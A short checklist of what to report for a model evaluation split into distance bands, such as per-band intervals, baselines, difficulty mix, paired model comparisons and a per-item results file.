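- the band edges, and the number of items and of independent groups in each band
- the score in each band with a Wilson or Bayesian interval
- lines for guessing and for nearest-neighbour lookup, or for the model before fine-tuning
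- a second curve under a different kind of representation
- the curve at a fixed mix of difficulty, and the source of the difficulty ratings
- the distance at which the test items run out, and the share of items in use that lie beyond it
- the weights behind any single summary number
- for two models, the paired difference in each band and any crossing point
- a file with each item's distance, difficulty rating and result
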